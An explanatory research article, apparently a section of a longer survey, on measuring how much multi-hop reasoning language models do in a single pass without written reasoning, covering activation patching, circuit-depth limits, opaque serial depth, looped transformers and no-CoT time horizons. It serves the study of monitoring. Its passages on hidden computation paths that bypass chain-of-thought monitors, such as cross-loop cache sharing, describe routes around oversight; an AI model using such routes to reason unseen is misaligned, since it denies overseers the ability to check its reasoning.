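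### Changing the age inside the model

These checks make a shortcut less likely, but they don't test the computation directly. Researchers can do that with patching, in which they replace activations in one run with those from another and test whether the output changes.

Kant died at 79, and element 79 is gold. Researchers first run the model on the Tesla question and confirm that it answers radon. They then run the same question with Kant's name, confirm that it answers gold, and save the residual-stream vectors. Finally, they run the Tesla question again, but at a chosen layer, say layer 15, they replace the vector at the word "died" with the corresponding one from the Kant run, and the later layers continue from there. If the model now answers gold, something in that vector determined the answer.

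The vector at "died" may carry Kant's name rather than his age, and a later layer could then look up how old he was when he died. The vector could also already carry gold, because the question mentions elements before it mentions the person. The researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the donor, which is the run that supplies the replacement vector. The painter Claude Monet also died at 86, so a vector from a question about him should leave the answer at radon. The researchers could also take the vector for "79" from the sentence "This is about the number 79", which mentions neither Kant nor elements. If that vector produces gold, the later layers must be using the number.

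*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) includes a large version of the Monet test. It uses looped transformers, which run some of their layers more than once before emitting a token, on chains of ten hops. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different relation, the model kept its original answer in 98.33% to 99.52% of cases after the researchers replaced the whole vector. They also tried a narrower patch,

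*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*h*_donor − *h*),

where *h* is the original vector and *P* keeps only the directions that a probe has linked to the identity of the entity. With this patch the model kept its answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases. In the Tesla example, *P* would pick out the directions for age, so the patch would change 86 to 79 and leave most of the other information in place.

An unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores the patched position. To rule this out, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, replaced the vector with random noise and confirmed that performance dropped. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes further controls for patching written steps, and these also apply to the no-CoT case. One changes the original fact in the prompt, which should change the answer. Another patches activations after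 the model has answered, which should have no effect. If either control gives the wrong result, the researchers should suspect their patching code before drawing conclusions about the model.

Patching can also help a model do something it wasn't doing. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, took entity vectors from neutral sentences of the form "This is about Japan" and inserted them where the model should have had the intermediate. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-hop questions about its own knowledge from 51% to 68%. On some of these questions, the model evidently had no usable intermediate until Shi supplied one. So a researcher needs to test both the neutral "79", which shows that the later layers can use a number, and the vector from the Kant question, which shows whether the model puts a usable number there by itself.

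Shi used the same method to explain why fine-tuned facts compose poorly. After fine-tuning, a model could say that a person was now a citizen of Japan, but usually couldn't name the head of state of that person's country. At the phrase describing the country, its activations still resembled the old country more than the new one. On Qwen2.5, replacing them with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% across several fine-tuning methods. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% on any of the three models tested. The model could do the second hop but didn't have the right input. This fits Balesni and colleagues' speculation that fine-tuning teaches a model to output the bridge entity but not to use it for another lookup. However, Shi's bridge entities were real and familiar to the model, so the result may not explain the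 failures with two invented facts.

Failure to change the answer is harder to interpret than success. The patch may have come too late. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Shi's replacement worked best between layers 2 and 10 and failed in the late layers. The model may also have more than one route to the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats the probability of an answer as a mixture of routes, which for the Tesla question would be

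*P*(radon) ≈ *P*(hops) × *P*(86 | Tesla) × *P*(radon | 86) + *P*(direct) × *P*(radon | direct).

*P*(hops) and *P*(direct) are the weights of the two routes. Changing 86 to 79 affects only the route through the age. If the direct route is strong enough, the model will still answer radon even though it computed 86. Balesni and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues that found such a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with real two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits.

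Researchers can patch other parts of the computation too, and Brauer and colleagues swapped answers between examples by transplanting KV-cache entries.

### Looking for the bridge and its use

In 2024, Yang and colleagues used interventions of this kind on LLaMA-2 models, which are now several generations old. They measured whether the bridge entity appeared in the activations and, separately, whether the model used it.

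For the first measurement, they gave the model the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title. They recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then checked whether it was lower when they changed the song to "Thriller" or "the singer" to "a plagiarist". By chance, the original prompt would score higher half of the time. When they changed the entity (here, the song), the original scored higher up to 71% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and up to 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

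To measure use, they compared the model's next-token probabilities on the two-hop prompt, *p*₂, with those on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", *p*₁. Their consistency score was

−½*H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½*H*(*p*₁, *p*₂),

where *H* is the cross-entropy, which is smaller when two distributions agree. They nudged the activation in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder and checked whether consistency also rose. It did so in up to 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance is again 50%. Both measurements succeeded together in at most 46% of cases in the smallest model, against 25% by chance.

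These percentages count only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as one large enough to alter the answer. The study therefore shows that the two-hop route exists but gives little evidence of how much it contributes. The results also varied widely by question type. For the two hops together, the threshold for strong evidence was 64% (80% squared), and at most 12 of the 52 types exceeded it. The abstract's claim that some types use the route in more than 80% of prompts thus seems to describe each hop separately, not both together.

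The consistency score doesn't require a correct answer, an advantage that most later tests of monitors lack. If a model gives the same wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother in response to both prompts, it may well have computed "Stevie Wonder" as the intermediate.

### What scoring only correct answers hides

Researchers usually get clean labels by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly. Pepper and colleagues, for example, kept 12% of TwoHopFact. A correct answer is some evidence that the model retrieved the intermediate, but this filter leaves out cases where the model retrieved the intermediate and then failed to use it.

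Suppose a model knows both facts for each of 100 questions. It computes the intermediate on 60 of them but completes the second hop on only 30 of those. It gets another 10 questions right through shortcuts, without computing the intermediate. The researcher keeps the 40 correct answers and assumes the model computed the intermediate in all of them. A perfect monitor scores only 75%, because it detects no intermediate in the 10 shortcut cases and the researcher counts those as errors. The researcher also never tests the monitor on the 30 questions where the model computed the intermediate but answered incorrectly.

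Real models do fail in this way. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers that Shi collected from fine-tuned models were the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" in reply to a question about a head of state. Shi's fine-tuning had taught the models to give the bridge entity as an answer, so the share is probably lower for ordinary facts. But Balesni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Biran and colleagues that models often resolve the first hop without using the result.

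Zhang and colleagues studied these failures more closely by training a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. The model learned all the individual facts but saw only some of them combined into two-hop questions. It could later answer new combinations if the second fact came from the group it had practised combining. If the second fact came from outside that group, accuracy stayed near chance, although the lower layers still computed the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, so they couldn't use the bridge entity to look up another fact. Keeping only the questions this model answered correctly would remove nearly all questions of that kind from the test, including those where a monitor could have reported the right bridge entity.

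A better test would keep the wrong answers as a separate set and score the monitor on both sets. The labels for the wrong answers would be less certain, but the model's own answers to the first-hop questions could serve as provisional labels, and patching could confirm some of them. If a model fails a question that depends on Tesla's age, researchers could copy the vector for the age from that run into the Kant question. If the answer changes from gold to radon, the failed run contained a usable 86. If it doesn't change, the number may have been missing, or present in a form that the later layers couldn't use.

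## How layer depth limits the steps in one pass

The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps it can perform in a single forward pass. The limit is usually lower in practice because the model stores its facts in particular layers. For example, a model can compute the atomic number 86 and still fail to name radon because too few layers remain to look up the element.

### Counting layers along a path

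Write *h*(*i*, *l*) for the residual-stream vector at position *i* after layer *l*. In a standard transformer,

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *F*ₗ(*h*(1, *l* − 1), …, *h*(*i*, *l* − 1)),

where *F*ₗ stands for everything that layer *l* does. Its inputs come only from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. Now trace the answer "radon" backwards. The model reads it off the last position after the top layer, *L*. That vector depends on vectors at layer *L* − 1, which depend on vectors at layer *L* − 2, and so on. Each step back may move to an earlier word, but it always drops one layer, so after *L* steps the trace arrives at the embedded question. No chain of dependent steps in one pass can cross more than *L* layers.

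A longer prompt or extra filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence in one forward pass.

Written reasoning allows more steps in sequence, because each written token returns to the bottom layer as input. If a model with *L* layers writes *T* tokens before its answer, the longest path goes through all the layers *T* + 1 times, for a total of (*T* + 1) × *L* layers. For a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, the total is 80,080 layers, compared with 80 in a single pass.

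Written reasoning allows a longer chain of computation than a single pass, but each token carries forward much less information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a residual-stream vector holds thousands of numbers. Written reasoning therefore suits problems that break into steps with short results, such as "86".

### What the theorems cover

Complexity theorists have made versions of this argument rigorous by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The relevant class of problems is TC⁰, which contains problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer and whose size grows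 only polynomially. The gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numbers have on the order of log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens. For *d* layers, the circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*, where *a* is the constant depth needed to add *n* numbers. The depth grows with the number of layers but not with the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number format.

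To use this result to show that a transformer can't solve a particular problem in one pass, one must show that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that many ordinary problems do, but nobody has proved it for any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Earlier work has shown that a log-precision transformer can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes out its steps in a chain of thought.

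Function composition gives limits that need no unproven assumption. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), a single layer must find *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *f* and *g* are functions with *n* possible inputs each. The paper proves that the layer can't always succeed if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*,

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the embedding dimension and *p* the number of bits of precision. The proof imagines three people, one who knows *f*, one who knows *g* and one who knows *x*. In a single layer they get only one round of messages, so the person who knows *f* must send a message before anyone has worked out *g*(*x*). To be safe, that message would have to describe all of *f*, which takes *n* log *n* bits. For a layer with 64 heads, an embedding dimension of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, the inequality holds only once *n* passes about 450,000.

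Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional result of this kind for more than one layer. Their task is to apply *L* functions in sequence, each taking the previous result as an input. A model with *L* layers can't do it if *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)), where *n* is now the length of the prompt and *d* the dimension of each head. A small model with *L* + 1 layers can, and so can a one-layer model that writes out *L* steps. The difficulty depends on the order of the prompt. The function to apply last comes first, and information can't flow from later positions to earlier ones, so the model can't compute at that function's position which input it will receive. An encoder, in which information can flow in both directions, needs only about log *L* layers for the same task, so the number of hops doesn't translate directly into a number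 of layers.

The theorem also applies only to prompts far longer than real ones. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so even if *Hdp* were only 2, a prompt would need at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit and gives no figure for any model in use.

None of these results rules out answering the Tesla question in one pass. The question needs only two lookups, and even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers. The composition theorems also assume that the functions are in the prompt, whereas a model has Tesla's age and the periodic table in its weights. They require a correct answer for every possible pair of functions. Most importantly, the theorems describe what a network of a given size could do with the best possible weights, and training may produce weights that manage far fewer steps.

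### Facts stored in layers already passed

A model can fail at the second lookup even with many layers left, if the fact it needs is stored in earlier layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped the queries it could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then compared the queries the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

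To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation encodes. With activations from the end of the song title, this produced the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier on incorrect answers.

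The researchers then tried back-patching, in which they record the vector at a late layer, run the same prompt again and insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. If a model computed 86 only at layer 20, after the layers that hold its knowledge of the periodic table, it could then use that knowledge to find the element if the vector were inserted at layer 8. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, with the highest rate in Pythia 6.9B and about 57% in LLaMA 3 70B.

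These rates are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some rescues may be luck. The successful patches clustered at low target layers, as the explanation predicts, but patches there also disturb the computation most, which gives them more chances to change the answer. The researchers don't offer the method as a practical fix, because they had to know the right answer to pick the layers. They expect a chain of thought to work far better.

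Back-patching gives the model both more layers to work in and access to facts stored in lower layers. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates these two effects. Their eight-layer model had failed when it hadn't been trained to use the second fact in a two-hop question, so they trained a version whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four. This version still applied eight layers, so the maximum number of sequential steps was unchanged, but its top half could now look up any fact that its bottom half could.

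Accuracy on the questions that had stayed near chance rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and to 84% when both were. A version built like Llama scored 83% and 54%. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the two designs scored between 62% and 79%. The researchers also tried keeping the ordinary design and giving the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as activations instead of tokens, and this helped considerably too. So the original model's failures didn't come from having too few layers.

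These models are tiny, and a large model trained on a fact in many contexts may be able to retrieve it at several depths. Storage order also can't be the whole explanation, because when Balesni and colleagues trained the two sets of facts into the right layers of Llama 3 8B, the model still couldn't combine them.

A monitor needs to read the right token position as well as the right layer. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in early layers at the end of the phrase that describes it. At the end of the prompt, they could read it only in the middle or upper layers, and in just 25% to 75% of cases. On the Tesla question, a monitor that reads only the last position could miss an 86 that the model computed at "died".

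### Measuring depth between readable steps

Layer counts work reasonably well for comparing similar models, but designs differ in how much computation they do in one layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure, opaque serial depth, that doesn't depend on what counts as a layer. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read.

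To calculate it, they treat the whole computation, including every forward pass, as one circuit. They mark the readable nodes, normally the input and output tokens, and look for the longest path that doesn't pass through another marked node. Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*. For a standard transformer with vectors of width *D* and a context of *n* tokens, the total is of order

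*L*(log *n* + log *D*).

If people can't read the chain of thought, the path continues through every written token, so the number of steps in one pass is multiplied by the number of tokens. The same *T* × *L* count now measures how much reasoning could go unseen.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weights models, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *n* for a context of *n* tokens. At the longest context the model supports, that is 11,662, only about 3% more than for a single token. Depth is measured in elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, and a single factual lookup may use hundreds of them, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning.

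The measure depends heavily on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a step, or whether training tied the step to human language. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the second idea into rules. A step counts as a readable bottleneck if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model so that it treats the output as a different type of data.

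They call the result NLS depth. For a standard transformer it is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *d* is the width of the vectors, *S* is the sequence length and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have an NLS depth of about 6,880. Because the two groups allow different gates, their figures aren't directly comparable.

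A developer can work out NLS depth before training a model, so it is useful for deciding what to build. But it doesn't account for how training changes the text, a limitation Sheffield and colleagues accept deliberately. If reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth would stay the same. A low score means the model can't compute far between tokens, but people may still not understand the tokens.

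DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, is the clearest example of how much the choice of readable steps matters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it was adapted from, which writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma instead starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of possible tokens, weighted by their probability.

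| Model | Readable steps | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | input and output tokens | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | input, output and the state between revisions | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma | input and output only | 608,016 |

All three figures assume a context of 256,000 tokens. The largest is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4, but it also assumes 48 revisions. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

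The two DiffusionGemma figures describe the same model. To justify the lower one, the researchers reduced the blended vectors to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%, without hurting performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks. With the 3% cutoff, most of the remaining tokens were predictions of the final text at that position or nearby. With the top-eight limit, many tokens were hard to interpret, probably because the model often gave most of the probability to its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary. This is decent evidence that people could read this model's intermediate state. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth, because vectors with no clear counterpart in human text carry information from one revision to the next.

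Upper bounds can also mislead when comparing ordinary models. The upper bound for Gemma 4 31B is only 13,750, much lower than for the 26B model, a mixture-of-experts design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had expected mixture-of-experts models to have lower depth than dense ones, based on a test design with 28 layers. The reversal may come from how the software lays out the calculation, since their automatic calculator measures the circuit that the code implies. For Gemma 3, its results were about 28% higher than the researchers' hand calculations.

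### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, which reuse layers before emitting a token, get more depth from the same weights. If a model runs its whole stack *k* times, the limit for one token rises from *L* to *k* × *L*, so 60 layers run twice give the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. These models usually keep separate cached keys and values for each loop, so the second loop reads only what it wrote at earlier positions. The limit of *k* × *L* therefore still holds.

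Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, studied two looped models from the Ouro family, one with 24 layers and one with 48, each running its layers four times. Ouro models produce a prediction after every loop, so the researchers could measure how the answers improved. They gave the models scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours, and asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The smaller model chose the right colour 58.3% of the time after one loop and 93.8% after three. The larger model improved from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both answered more than 95% of the matching one-hop questions correctly after a single loop.

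Even 48 layers weren't enough for reliable two-hop answers, although both facts were in the prompt and two hops should easily fit in that many layers. Ouro may be a special case, because a model trained with four loops has less need to complete the computation in the first loop.

Mu and Wang then took the attention queries computed at the last position in loop 3 and inserted them at the same layers in loop 1. A query determines what an attention head searches for. In the two models, this corrected 89.8% and 96.9% of the questions that the model had answered wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, close to chance with four options. The information in the prompt was therefore already accessible in loop 1, but the model hadn't computed which box to look up. This test used layers fixed in advance, unlike back-patching, so luck is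 a much less likely explanation. On natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

Sharing the cache between loops weakens the limit much more. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues, which proposes a looped transformer, also describes a version that shares the cache between different depths. Suppose a model runs four loops but keeps only two cache slots per token, so that loop 3 overwrites what loop 1 stored and loop 4 overwrites what loop 2 stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads keys and values that the third loop computed for the previous token. Information therefore passes from a late stage of the computation back to an early one without becoming text.

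This can repeat at every token, lengthening the path by about two loops each time. With 50 layers per loop and 1,000 generated tokens, the path could cross around 100,000 layers, compared with 200 if each loop had its own cache. The tokens themselves could be meaningless. The same problem is more obvious in models that reason in continuous vectors, since they feed a hidden state back in as the next input.

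Korbak and colleagues' claim that only written reasoning carries information from later layers to earlier ones doesn't hold for such a design. A test without chain of thought may still be safe if the answer is a single token, because software usually processes a prompt in parallel. It runs loop 1 at every position before starting loop 2, so no late states exist yet when loop 1 runs. If the software processes the prompt one token at a time, the extra depth is available before the model has written anything, and a hidden intermediate result could develop over many positions.

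### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Some press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to concerns about the architecture by saying that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The statement would rule out a very deep loop for each token, but the exact limit is unclear. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki didn't say whether he was counting layers or elementary operations, or whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. Astra could share its cache between loops and still fit the description if he meant one token, but not if he meant the longest unreadable path through a whole response. The statement also fits a model with no loops and up to twice as many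 ordinary layers as GPT-4.

Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth has grown slowly among open-weights models, and they estimate that doubling it through looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. They add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

They say greater depth may be why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but that the cause is unclear. Pachocki agrees that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable, but says the reasons don't depend on architecture changes. A deeper model could explain Astra's strong results without written reasoning, but so could better training. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to disclose how many layers Astra runs for each token and which earlier states those layers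 can read. With an open-weights model, researchers can look up both in the code before testing a monitor.

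## How much current models work out without writing

A model's layer count sets only an upper limit on the steps it can do in one pass. Testing a monitor requires knowing what the model can do in practice, because a question is useful only if the model can answer it without writing anything.

### Two and three hops through ordinary facts

Greenblatt's dataset, the source of the Tesla question, measures this for facts that models learned in pretraining. Each chain of questions starts with one whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. A template turns that number, *n*, into another question: which element has atomic number *n*, which US state was the *n*th to join the union, or who won a certain prize in the year 1900 + *n*. Some templates add a step from the state to its motto, flower or number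 of counties, or from the prizewinner to their date of birth.

In one three-hop question, the model must name the flower of the nth state to join the Union, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. A monitor therefore has two intermediate answers to find, 37 and Nebraska.

In Greenblatt's main results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. For all four results, he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, and the models did worse without it.

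| Model | Hops | With filler | Without filler | Share of no-filler successes that aren't lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 60% | 46% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 34% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 31% | 17% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 7% | 5% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from Greenblatt's limit on guessing. If a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Greenblatt kept *g* below 5%, so the column uses 5% as the worst case. Luck could then explain every three-hop question that Opus 4 got right, in which case a researcher would learn nothing by looking for intermediates in those runs. Gemini's correct two-hop answers are much less likely to be guesses, though the calculation doesn't account for shortcuts.

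All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Those were its best results from trying a plain prompt, added filler and repeated questions. Newer models don't always do better, as Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

The choice of facts also matters a lot. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about elements and states, which he expected models to recall well, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, which he tentatively attributes to its unusually good recall of facts about prizewinners. Results on single questions are even harder to predict. With filler, Gemini answered the Pushkin question correctly but failed when nickel's atomic number replaced Pushkin's age, making the steps 28, Texas and the bluebonnet. Researchers therefore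 have to test each question on the model they are studying, because a model may fail to combine facts even when they are famous.

### Recalling facts and chaining them

Models are much better at recalling several facts in parallel than at using one fact to find the next. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two test questions. One was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

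The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is only 82, but the model must then recall that element 82 is lead. Opus 4.5 failed every time, and Gemini succeeded in 20% of attempts without filler. Greenblatt found the same drop on larger sets of similar questions. With filler, Gemini gave the correct sum 89% of the time but the correct element only 36% of the time. Opus 4.5, which saw each question five times in the prompt, gave the correct sum 85.7% of the time and the correct element 7.3% of the time.

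The sums also suggest that a model may work with approximate numbers. When Gemini had to recall and add six numbers, again with filler, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. These were final answers, and nobody has shown that intermediates are also approximate. But if a model sometimes represents Tesla's age as "about 86", a label that accepts only the exact age would penalise a monitor for accurately reporting the model's approximate value.

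Gemini and Claude are closed models, so outside researchers can't read their activations. *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) is more useful to them because it tests DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three model families with open weights. With reasoning switched off and no facts supplied in the prompt, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions built from Wikidata. They correctly answered at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they had memorized every fact needed.

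The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. In this test, the entities had invented names, and each chain was hidden among 16 decoys that used the same relations. All three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops, but at six hops Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. The models can evidently follow several links in one pass, so much of their trouble with ordinary facts comes from having to retrieve each one from memory in time for the next step.

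Accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71% when the prompt gave the same kind of facts with real names. Both versions of the prompt contained all the facts the models needed, so memory must have helped. It may have made the links easier to follow, or let the models connect the two ends of a chain by association without following the links. The second possibility is a reason to prefer invented names in a monitoring test.

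Even short chains can be hard in another format. On artificial graphs, the same models named a neighbour of the starting node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9% to 40%. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

### From success rates to minutes

Hops are a poor unit for a chess puzzle or a programming problem. To compare such tasks, researchers estimate a no-CoT time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. They record how long each task takes a person and whether the model solves it, then fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, which can be written as

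*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *P*(*t*) is the model's success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. If *s* is small, the curve is nearly flat, and a slight change in the success rates can move *h* a long way.

Greenblatt used this approach on maths problems, with a language model's estimates of human times, and put Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes. In June 2026, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extended it to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. The *Think Fast* benchmarks cover maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text.

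Human time means the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model. Some benchmarks included this data, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates. As a check that doesn't involve people, they also measured how many reasoning tokens each question needs. OpenAI's o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt.

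Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. Since 2019, the horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days), and the horizon in tokens every 437 days. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days for agentic software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then came from written reasoning.

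The trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. It held when the researchers left out individual models or kept only questions with measured human times. The interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The suite also includes some questions that mainly test factual recall, and a fact that takes a person minutes to remember may take a model a single lookup.

### GPT-6 Astra and the top of the scale

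The trend implied a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to have passed that already. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on maths competition problems. AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that the estimate may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

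OpenAI reports a similar jump in its own tests, including on tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number and so can't reason in its answer. It calls this ability concerning for oversight, because a monitor has less to read when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run of Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. The researchers told the model to give its answer as the first token, set its reasoning effort to low, and found that it used essentially no reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These high scores made it hard to fit a curve relating success rate to task length. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit was a very flat curve, with *h* = 2.5 hours and *s* = 0.276. On that curve, Astra solves 80% of one-minute tasks, half of the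 tasks that take two and a half hours, and about 27% of those that take 96 hours.

The researchers didn't believe this result and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the best fit to 18.7 minutes. The new figure depends heavily on how many benchmarks they add and how long the imaginary tasks are.

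| Invented benchmarks with a score of zero | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no usable upper limit |
| one, at 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

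Their published range of 8 minutes to 1 hour comes from the version with ten, and they think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One reader of the post asked what evidence supports the zeros, since the fitted curve doesn't predict them. The researchers replied that they can infer little from the curve when so many benchmarks are saturated, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. From the plotted results, another reader thought Astra might well solve half of any new tasks that take two to four hours, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

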